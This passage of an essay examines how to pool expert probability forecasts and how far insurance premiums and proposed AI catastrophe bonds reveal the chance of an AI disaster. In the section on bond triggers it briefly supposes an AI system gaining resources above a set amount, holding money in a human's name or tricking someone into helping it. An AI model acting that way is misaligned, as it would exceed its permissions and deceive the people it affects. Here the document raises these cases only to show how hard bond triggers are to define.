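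One reader objected to the arithmetic mean with a lottery example. If nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10, the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a ticket look like a good buy. The argument for the arithmetic mean depends on the tenth person being as likely to be right as anyone else.

The geometric mean suits cases where experts are all estimating the same figure and their errors are multiplicative. An expert estimating a 1 percent risk may be as likely to say 0.1 percent as 10 percent, and those errors cancel only when the odds are averaged geometrically. Probabilities have more room above 1 percent than below it, so random errors raise their ordinary average. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, describe this as a compression of the scale near 0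 and 1. The geometric mean also gives the same answer whether experts update on new evidence before or after their estimates are pooled, provided they agree on how strong the evidence is.

Extremizing has a different justification. Each forecaster has only part of the available information and so stays closer to 50 percent than the whole group's knowledge would warrant. If two people have separate evidence, pooling should move the answer further than either went alone. But for a rare event, 50 percent is the wrong starting point. Suppose two experts both start from a 1 percent chance of a disaster, each finds separate evidence, and each ends at 5 percent. Their evidence points toward the disaster, and the correct combination, which counts the shared starting point only once, is

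pooled odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π)/π,

where π is the starting probability. This gives 21.5 percent. Simply multiplying the odds, which amounts to extremizing from 50 percent, gives 0.28 percent. An extremizing formula tuned on elections could therefore push a catastrophe estimate in the wrong direction.

### What resolved questions show

*Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Satopää et al., 2014) tested these formulas on forecasts from about 1,300 people on 69 questions about world politics. The geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the arithmetic mean and the median, and extremizing it improved accuracy further.

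The geometric mean of odds was also more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median on 847 resolved Metaculus questions. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, was 0.130, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the arithmetic mean (lower is better). Extremizing with γ = 2.5 didn't help, scoring 0.131. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the arithmetic mean's score to 0.122, twice the gain from switching to the geometric mean.

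Any reasonable way of combining forecasts seems to beat relying on one forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median in the existential risk tournament improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. There was weak evidence that these medians beat predicting no change, but they didn't beat extending current trends. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a similar pattern for ten forecasts by an AI system. The mean, the median and a mean without the highest and lowest forecasts scored between 0.1138 and 0.1142, and all three did much better than one forecast picked at random.

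We can learn little about catastrophes from these results. The Metaculus comparison used probabilities between 1 and 99 percent, so it included no forecasts as low as 1 in 1,000. On ordinary questions, the formulas give nearly the same estimates, and their scores depend mostly on events that were never very unlikely.

Testing which mean is more accurate would require many rare events. Suppose three forecasters gave estimates of 0.1, 1 and 10 percent for each of 100 questions, and one event happened. The geometric mean is 1 percent, which implies one event, and the arithmetic mean is 3.7 percent, which implies 3.7. But if the arithmetic mean were right, the chance of seeing at most one event would still be 11 percent. For AI catastrophe, the choice between 1 and 3.7 percent has to depend on an argument about why the experts differ.

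### Cooke's method

All these formulas treat experts as equally good. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method, often called the classical model, that weights experts by how well they answer test questions. The questions concern quantities in the experts' field whose true values are unknown to the experts, but which the organizers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a low figure that the true value has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a median, and a high figure that it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding.

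A well-calibrated expert who answers 20 questions should find about one true value below the range, nine in the lower half, nine in the upper half and one above. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would, by chance, miss this pattern by at least as much as the real expert did:

C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)).

Here N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of true values that fell in interval i of the four, pᵢ is the expected share (5, 45, 45 and 5 percent), and χ²₃ is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom.

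An expert scores about 0.62 if, out of 20 true values, two fall below the expert's ranges, two fall above them and eight fall in each half. The score drops to 0.006 if four fall below, four fall above and six fall in each half.

The method also measures informativeness, which is higher when an expert's ranges are narrow. An expert's weight is calibration times informativeness, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. Suppose the second expert's much narrower ranges make them twice as informative as the first. Without a cutoff, the first expert still gets 98 percent of the weight, because the second expert's narrower ranges don't make up for being wrong too often.

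Cooke's method then takes a weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' probability distributions. This is frequency blending, with weights based on the experts' measured performance instead of assumed weights.

In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) reviewed 33 studies. Performance weights outperformed equal weights in 32 of them when tested on the same questions used to set the weights. For a fairer test, they repeatedly set the weights with 80 percent of the questions and checked the result on the rest. Performance weights then did better in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that multiplies calibration by informativeness. The advantage came from informativeness. On new questions, the performance-weighted ranges were much narrower than the equally weighted ones but somewhat less well calibrated. For a catastrophe estimate, where the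 main danger is a range that leaves out the truth, the loss in calibration could matter more than the gain in informativeness.

In 2008, Robert Clemen found no clear advantage over equal weights when he weighted experts by their answers to test questions. He left out one question at a time and tested the weights on it. This was probably too harsh, because leaving out a question raises the weight of experts who got it badly wrong, and the weights are then tested on that same question. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, doubt more broadly that test questions can reliably measure expertise, so they expect little benefit from unequal weights.

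Their objection is especially serious for AI catastrophe. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) note in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy comes slowly in this area and that good stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The tournament's results so far support this, since short-run accuracy was nearly unrelated to views on long-term risk. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance.

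Questions about the steps of a scenario seem more promising than questions about AI in general. For the invented attack on infrastructure, organizers could ask:

- how many attempted break-ins a group of electricity companies recorded last quarter
- what share of hacking tasks an unreleased model completed in a test
- how many days utilities took to replace damaged equipment after past accidents
- how much the costliest outage of a given year cost, compared with the tenth costliest

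The last two steps matter most, because the example's result depended mainly on how often an outage grows into a disaster. An expert on hackers may estimate the first two steps well but know nothing about electrical transformers, which is a reason to weight experts separately for each step. But SaferAI's simulations keep each expert's answers linked across steps, and separate weights would break that link.

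Even good test questions can't check very small probabilities directly. If an expert gives each of 100 independent events a 0.1 percent chance and the true chance of each is 1 percent, there is still a 37 percent chance that none of them happens.

### Experts who read the same sources

In the example of two experts who both moved from 1 to 5 percent, the combined estimate was 21.5 percent only because they had separate evidence. If both had read the same incident report, it should be 5 percent. Under Tammet and colleagues' analysis, the geometric mean is correct here, because two people repeating the same evidence should count as one. The experts' estimates are the same in both cases, so whoever combines them has to ask what evidence each is based on.

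Shared sources also limit what a larger panel can achieve. If every expert's error has the same variance and any two errors have a correlation ρ, the average of n experts is as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If experts' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, ten experts are only as informative as 3.6 independent ones, and 1,000 are only as informative as about five. Insurers face the same limit when they cover many houses that share one unknown fire rate. A survey of 1,000 AI researchers who trained on similar work and read the same few arguments may give a very stable median that is no more accurate than that of a small, varied panel.

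Guy Carpenter (2011), a reinsurance broker, wrote that using several catastrophe models reduces many kinds of error, but not the error from the short historical record, which all the modelers use. Calder, Couper and Lo write that blending works better the more the models' data and assumptions differ. Ten runs of one language model probably share more errors than estimates from ten people.

Adding a different source helps only if that source is good. Latchman (2014), writing for the modeling company AIR, warned that blending a good model with a poor one can make the result worse. Inviting people with unusual opinions is therefore not enough to fix dependence among estimates.

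Panels can reduce the risk of counting the same evidence more than once by recording each expert's first estimate before discussion and asking which evidence influenced it most. If eight of ten experts name the same paper, the organizer can ask how much their estimates would change if that paper were wrong. Discussion can correct misunderstandings, but estimates that converge afterward are no longer separate pieces of evidence.

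### When one number hides too much

In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent. The arithmetic mean is about 10 percent, and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7 percent. Suppose a safeguard would halve the risk and is worth its cost only if it lowers the risk by at least 1 percentage point. Someone who used the arithmetic mean would agree with the concerned group that it is worth buying, while someone who used the geometric mean would agree with the skeptics that it is not. The choice of formula would therefore determine the decision, even if no one had judged which group has the better case.

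The combined estimate also depends on who counts as a member. Weighting each group equally is a choice, and weighting each person equally lets whoever chooses the participants decide the result. A formula can't correct for how the participants were chosen, as with the four hurricane scientists in Bermuda.

Averaging can hide something that all the estimates have in common. Calder, Couper and Lo illustrate blending with an example adapted from the statistician Lenny Smith. Suppose three maps each show a river 1 meter deep except for one 3-meter hole, and each map puts the hole in a different place. The average depth at any point is at most 1.7 meters, so a tall person might decide to wade across, even though every map shows that the walker will reach a 3-meter hole.

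Organizers of an AI survey can make the same mistake. Suppose three experts each consider a different route to catastrophe the most likely, and give that route a probability of 10 percent and the other two 0.1 percent each. If the routes are mutually exclusive, every expert puts the total risk at 10.2 percent. But the median for each route is 0.1 percent, and the three medians add up to only 0.3 percent. To estimate the total risk, organizers should add up each expert's probabilities before pooling across experts.

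Some users need a single figure, as an insurer does when it quotes a price. Others can work with a set of probabilities, an approach that *Opinion Pooling* surveys alongside the averaging formulas. Keeping the groups separate also lets an observer learn from events. Suppose the concerned group gave a 60 percent chance of a particular warning sign within five years, the skeptics gave 20 percent, and an observer trusted both groups equally. If the sign appears, the observer should give the concerned group three times as much weight as the skeptics, and the arithmetic mean of their catastrophe estimates rises from 10 to 15 percent. If it doesn't appear, the mean falls to about 7 percent. The observer could not calculate either figure from the original 10 percent alone.

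## What does a premium say about probability, and should a forecast carry a margin?

A market price might be a better source of probabilities than a survey, because investors who bet against a disaster lose money when it happens, while panel members usually lose nothing if their combined estimate is wrong. The simplest contract to test this with is the catastrophe bond. Investors put up money that an insurer or another sponsor can take if a specified disaster happens. Until then, the money is invested in safe assets, and the investors receive the interest plus an extra payment from the sponsor, called the spread.

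Suppose a bond pays a spread of 10 percent a year, and investors lose everything if the disaster happens. Investors who only wanted to break even would accept this if the yearly chance of disaster was 10 percent. Real investors want more than that. The market calls the ratio of the spread to the expected loss the multiple, so

implied probability = spread ÷ multiple.

The implied probability is 5 percent if investors demand twice the expected loss, 3.3 percent if they demand three times, and 2 percent if they demand five times. If the disaster could cost them only part of their money, these percentages are the expected loss as a share of that money, and the probability of losing any of it is higher.

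### How much the multiple moves

For hurricanes and earthquakes, a modeling firm estimates the expected loss, so anyone can calculate the multiple. Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026), from a trade publication that tracks these bonds, gives the average for new bonds in the second quarter of several years. The last column applies each average to the bond that pays 10 percent:

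| Second quarter of | Average multiple | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.23 | 4.5% |
| 2023 | 4.82 | 2.1% |
| 2025 | 3.14 | 3.2% |
| 2026 | 2.29 | 4.4% |

Hurricane Ian, which fell between the dates of the first two rows, cost insurers more than $50 billion. After a disaster like that, investors who still have money to lend can demand more for the same risk, but they may also trust the models less. The price doesn't show which explanation is right. If investors in 2023 thought the true expected loss was twice the modeled one, they were asking for 2.4 times their own estimate, about the same as in 2021.

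The consultancy Lane Financial, quoted in Artemis' *Catastrophe bond market expected total return just 6% for 2026* (2026), finds that periods of high prices tend to last two or three years. Periods of low prices after the September 11 attacks and after Japan's Tohoku earthquake lasted about four years. Lane Financial put the multiple at 2.13 at the end of 2025, which equals or falls below its lowest level in the previous 25 years.

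Price and modeled risk can move in opposite directions. According to Artemis' *Catastrophe bond market coupon falls 4.5% in August* (2026), the average spread across the market fell from 6.07 to 5.05 percent in the year to August 2026, while the expected loss rose from 2.24 to 2.50 percent, the highest since the data began in 2010. Anyone who assumed that spreads were a constant multiple of expected loss would have concluded that risk fell by 17 percent, although modeled risk rose by 12 percent. Evans (2026) reported in *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017* that spreads were at their lowest since 2017 by the end of October. Part of that autumn fall is seasonal and reflects lower risk, because less of the hurricane season remains.

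The multiple is also much higher for rare events. The safest bond sold in the second quarter of 2026 had an expected loss of 0.13 percent, and no bond paid a spread below 1.95 percent, so its multiple was at least 15. The riskiest had an expected loss of 13.09 percent and paid 26 percent, a multiple of 2. One likely reason is that investors want a minimum return for tying up their money. If they insist on 2 percentage points more than the expected loss, the multiple is 1.2 for an expected loss of 10 percent and 21 for an expected loss of 0.1 percent. Prices are therefore least reliable as a guide to probability for rare events, the kind AI forecasters care about.

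### Ordinary premiums

A premium is harder to interpret than a spread, because the contract and the law also affect it. If a policy pays at most $25 million, its price is the same whether the disaster would cost the customer $30 million or $30 billion. An exclusion for AI removes that risk from the price entirely, and a backstop removes part of it. In the earlier flood example, a free backstop cut the insurer's expected loss from $1,000 to $360 per house, so an observer who didn't know about the backstop would infer a 0.36 percent chance of a flood instead of 1 percent. Where a regulator limits prices, as in Florida, the premium may reflect only that limit.

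Even without regulation, an insurer's own opinion may barely affect the price. Bradley points out that competition usually forces insurers to accept the market price. Each insurer calculates the price it would like, then decides how much cover to sell at the going rate. An insurer that thinks a risk is underpriced sells little cover for it, so an outsider would learn more about its beliefs from its sales than from its prices.

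A premium sets an upper limit on the insurer's own estimate of the risk. An insurer that sells $1 million of cover against a total loss for $30,000 presumably thinks the chance of that loss is no more than 3 percent, unless it is deliberately losing money to win customers. Its actual estimate can be much lower. The 1981 study inferred one reactor accident in 400 reactor-years from nuclear premiums, but if insurers were charging three times their expected loss, the inferred rate would have been one in 1,200.

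### The lowest estimate wins

The seller's belief may itself be too low, because the company with the lowest estimate tends to win the customer, a problem known as the winner's curse. In Smith (2019), *Winner’s Curse*, a customer named Róisín asks several companies to insure her car. One company estimates that her policy will cost it €500, including expenses and capital, and has to choose a quote.

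Suppose the true cost is €500 for every company and each quotes its own estimate. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of €50. The lowest of three estimates then averages €458, the lowest of five €442, and the lowest of ten €423. With five companies competing, each would have to add about €58 to its estimate to break even on average.

The winner's curse is worse for rare events, because estimates of their probability differ by multiples rather than by a few percent. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1 percent, and five insurers' estimates are typically too high or too low by a factor of three. The lowest estimate will be around 0.28 percent. If that insurer charges three times the loss it expects, its premium will still be less than the true expected loss. Experienced insurers raise their quotes to allow for this, but an outsider can't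 tell whether they have raised them enough.

Catastrophe bonds suffer less from the curse, because many investors buy the same bond at the same price, which has to satisfy the least optimistic investor whose money the sponsor needs. When investors have a lot of money to put into few bonds, the sponsor can do without the more pessimistic ones. In the second quarter of 2026, 60 of 70 new bonds with full pricing data paid less than the middle of the range first offered to investors, and the average change across all 70 was a 10.2 percent fall. A few weeks of marketing don't change the chance of a hurricane, so these falls aren't evidence that the risk fell.

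### Catastrophe bonds for AI

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes that AI developers issue catastrophe bonds. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer would pay them a yearly coupon. If an AI disaster met the bond's trigger, the entity would release some or all of the money to pay for the damage. Reti and Weil expect hedge funds and specialist insurance funds to buy the bonds. They also suggest that regulators could require developers to hold a minimum amount of this cover to be licensed.

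The trigger determines what the price would forecast:

| Trigger | What investors would have to estimate | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Damages awarded by a court | The chance that a developer causes harm and a court holds it liable | Payment could take years |
| A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above a set amount | The chance of that event | The event may not be a catastrophe, and a catastrophe may happen without it |
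| Total AI losses across the industry | The chance that losses pass a threshold | Someone must decide which losses AI caused |

Reti and Weil think early bonds might combine these, so that a measurable event freezes the money until a court confirms liability. One reader of the article objected that the triggers are the hard part, and asked what would happen if an AI system held money in a human's name or tricked someone into helping it. Another problem is that the price of a bond tied to liability would move when the law changed, even if the danger stayed the same.

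The price they suggest comes from an assumed probability, so it can't be evidence for one. They start with an expected loss of 2 percent a year, then add a multiple of it to compensate investors for uncertainty:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%.

Artemis calculates the multiple by dividing the whole spread by the expected loss. By that definition, these are multiples of 5 to 7, although Reti and Weil cite Artemis data for a historical range of about 2 to 5. Their formula counts the expected loss twice, once on its own and once inside the multiple. If the bonds sold at 12 percent, an observer using a multiple of 2 would infer an expected loss of 6 percent, and one using a multiple of 7 would infer 1.7 percent.

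Investors would have reasons to demand a high multiple that are unrelated to the chance of disaster. Hurricanes seldom affect the stock market, but an AI disaster would probably bring down technology shares, so the bonds would lose money at the same time as investors' other holdings. Reti and Weil reply that investors could offset this by betting against those shares. The bonds would also be unfamiliar, and early bonds for cyberattacks paid extra because they were new. Executives at the broker Gallagher Securities thought that premium had mostly gone by late 2025, according to Artemis' *Cyber cat bond “innovation premium” largely eroded*. The rating agency AM Best thought it had only shrunk, according to Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*. If the premium on AI bonds fell in the same way, an AI disaster could seem to have become less likely when investors had only got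 used to the product.

A small market might also go a long time without a new price. *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (Evans, 2026) reported that by early September, no sponsor had issued a cyber bond in 2026 through the usual sales to large investors. And the prices of existing bonds may not reflect moderate dangers. *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence* (Willard, 2026) reports the investment manager Man Group's view that current cyber bonds can cope with any disruption from Anthropic's model for cybersecurity. If Man Group is right, the bonds' prices contain little information about AI-assisted attacks too small to trigger them.

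Reti and Weil argue that if nobody bought AI bonds at plausible prices, this would be a sign that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It would be a weak sign, since investors could also refuse because they didn't understand the trigger, had no model of the risk, or already owned too many technology shares.

Comparing bonds would be more useful than looking at any single price. If two developers issued bonds with the same trigger and investors demanded 8 percent from one and 12 percent from the other, the multiple would roughly cancel out, and investors would seem to think the second developer about 50 percent more dangerous. But Reti and Weil also want each developer's coupon to rise and fall with an independent index of its safety practices. The coupon would then reflect the index's formula, so an observer would have to infer investors' views from the bonds' resale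 prices.

### Losses too large for any contract to pay

Reti and Weil calculate that if five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. They think this could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. The entire catastrophe bond market was $65.6 billion in June 2026, too small to cover one $100 billion disaster. The market's size alone doesn't prevent a bond from yielding a forecast, because a bond can pay a fixed $100 million when total damage passes $100 billion. This arrangement works as long as there are still courts, banks and investors.

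A reader of Reti and Weil's article made the point that the worst catastrophes would leave "no courts, no measurement, no industry". Investors can ignore such an outcome when they set a price, because their money would be worthless whether or not they had bought the bond. If q is the yearly chance of a disaster that triggers the bond and leaves the financial system working, and r is the chance of a collapse that doesn't, the risk that matters to an investor is

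q ÷ (1 − r).

If q is 1 percent and there is no chance of collapse, the spread is 1 percent. With a 10 percent chance of collapse, the spread is 1.11 percent, so a tenfold increase in overall danger would raise it by about a ninth. People who expected a collapse might save less, which could push up interest rates in general, but the spread would not reflect that rise because it excludes the safe rate.

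Bonds with several thresholds, say $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion of damage, could still provide points on an exceedance curve. Extending that curve to human extinction would require an assumption about its shape that the bonds could not test. Extinction may also come about differently from a $10 billion disaster, in which case the curve for smaller disasters would not help estimate the probability of extinction.

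### Adding a margin to a forecast

Insurers start with a belief about the loss and add loads to reach a price. Some forecasters may be tempted to do the same with a probability, for example by reporting 2 percent to be safe when they believe the chance of a disaster is 1 percent.

An insurer's load pays for the capital behind its policies, which a forecaster doesn't need. A forecast corresponds to the expected loss, which in Walker and Dietz's rule doesn't depend on how cautious the insurer is.

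A hidden margin also misleads people who use the forecast. If a ministry triples every catastrophe estimate as a precaution, a forecast padded from 1 percent to 2 becomes 6 percent, when the ministry meant to act on 3. Or suppose an official can afford to reduce only one of two risks, each of which would do $10 billion of damage. If one forecaster believes 1 percent but reports 2, and the other believes and reports 1.5, the official will choose to reduce the smaller risk.

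It isn't always clear whether caution means raising or lowering an estimate. A cautious forecaster would raise the probability that AI helps someone make a weapon but lower the probability that a safeguard stops them. A forecaster who doesn't know how the figure will be used can't tell which way to adjust it.

Scoring would hardly discourage forecasters from adding a margin. Under the Brier score, reporting 2 percent when the correct probability is 1 percent worsens a forecaster's score by only 0.0001 points on average. Organizers therefore have to ask for the belief and the margin separately. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter 2026) renews the proposal that insurers price hypothetical AI disasters for the US government. If officials ask for a price, they should likewise ask how much of it is expected loss.

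### Routes that the model leaves out

A better argument for raising an estimate is that models omit things. Bradley notes that hurricane models ignore aerosols and pollution, and that measures of hazard leave out how fast floodwater flows and how long it stays. A forecaster can add a "leak" term for the chance that the outcome happens by a route the model doesn't list. This term is part of the forecaster's belief, not a margin. If the attacks in a model of AI misuse have a combined chance of 1 percent and the forecaster thinks unlisted ones add 0.4 percentage points, the right forecast is 1.4 percent.

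Leaving out the chance that a model is wrong matters most when its estimate is tiny. Suppose a model puts a risk at 1 in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the model is badly wrong and the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, and almost all of it comes from the possible error. The same 1 percent chance of error makes little difference to a large estimate. If the model gives 5 percent, and the true risk would be 50 percent if the model were badly wrong, the overall risk is 5.45 percent.

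This argument supports correcting a calculation that adds up the risks from listed routes, but not raising an expert's overall estimate, because an expert who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5 percent has probably already allowed for unknown routes. Models also leave out things that reduce the danger, such as better defenses or a government that reacts to early warnings, so a forecaster who corrects only for missing dangers will overestimate the risk.

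Ellsberg imagined someone who would act on his best estimate when betting pennies, which suggests a way to tell belief from caution. A forecaster who would use 1.4 percent for a bet of a few dollars believes the probability is 1.4 percent. If the forecaster raises it to 2 percent only when lives are at stake, the extra 0.6 percentage points are a margin, which should be left to whoever makes the decision.

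The size of the correction is harder to justify. One approach is to check how many past disasters followed a route the models of the time included. If six out of ten did, the modeled rate should go up by two thirds. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, but in a few years someone could check how many major AI-assisted cyberattacks fit none of the SaferAI team's nine scenarios. That would give a rough correction for cyberattacks, but not for other routes to catastrophe.

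### Probability and confidence

In his account of catastrophe insurance, Bradley separates three things that a padded forecast mixes together: the probability, the confidence that the evidence justifies, and the caution of the person deciding. He illustrates the first two with a forecast of rain. Someone might start with the share of days on which it rains, then consult the best weather models and several experts, and end up with the same probability but good reason to be more confident in it. The economist John Maynard Keynes called this the weight of evidence.

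A more precise claim deserves less confidence. In one of Bradley's illustrations, scientists have low confidence that the probability of flooding is 0.25 and medium confidence that it is between 0.2 and 0.3. These estimates come from his nested sets of models, and the insurer uses the narrowest range in which it has enough confidence.

He shows how this works with a formula that reinsurers commonly use:

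price = expected loss + ι × standard deviation of the loss,

where ι depends on the cost of capital, the tolerated chance of ruin and the insurer's other business. The insurer calculates the price for each probability in its range and takes the highest. For a contract that pays $1 million, with invented ranges and ι set at 0.1, the prices are:

| Confidence required | Yearly chance of a claim | Lowest acceptable price |
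|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | $19,950 |
| Medium | 0.5% to 2% | $34,000 |
| High | 0.1% to 5% | $71,800 |

An outsider who divided the highest price by the payout would infer a probability of about 7 percent, although the best estimate is 1 percent in every row. If new research narrowed the high-confidence range to between 0.5 and 2 percent, the cautious insurer's price would fall by more than half, even if the best estimate stayed the same.

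An AI panel could publish the first two columns of such a table and leave out the third, so that officials could apply their own standard. A safeguard that is worth its cost whenever the yearly risk exceeds 0.4 percent is justified at low and medium confidence, since even the bottom of the medium range is above that. At high confidence, it is unclear whether the safeguard is justified. A more expensive safeguard, worthwhile only above 3 percent, is not justified by the best estimate or the medium range, but an official who wanted to be highly confident of having enough protection might still buy it.

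It is hard to decide what counts as high confidence. Bradley expects scientists to have more evidence, of better quality and from more varied sources, before they claim it. Hurricane scientists have about 300 storms in their main US database, and he considers even that too few to distinguish well between the models. Experts on AI catastrophe have no comparable record, so their confidence labels could become another set of opinions. A panel could at least attach percentages to its ranges and check them with test questions, as Cooke's method does, though good results on those questions would be weaker evidence that its ranges for extinction are reliable.

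### What a government needs from a forecast

An insurer's survival constraint limits how often the company fails. As Bradley observes, this limit doesn't depend on the absolute losses and benefits at stake. An $8 billion loss and an $800 billion loss would both ruin a company with $2 billion, but to a government the second is a hundred times as large. A government must also consider deaths and damage that no policy covers, and it can't avoid a risk by declining to insure it.

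For a disaster of moderate size, a government may have less reason than an insurer to pay for caution. A safeguard that costs $100 million a year and halves a 1 percent annual chance of a $15 billion loss prevents $75 million of expected losses a year, so it isn't worth buying on that basis. But a company that insured the risk at three times its expected loss would pay $450 million a year, and the safeguard could save it $225 million of that, so the company should buy it. The US government could spread a $15 billion loss over the whole population at about $45 per person, so it has little reason to use the insurer's price.

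This reasoning fails for a disaster that would kill hundreds of millions of people, because nobody outside it could share the loss. A government might reasonably demand high confidence that the risk is low before it allowed a possibly dangerous system to be built. It would have to weigh that caution against the medicines and other benefits people would lose if the danger turned out to be imaginary. How to balance the two is a political choice, and elected officials can't defend or revise it if forecasters have already made part of it by adding a margin to the probability.
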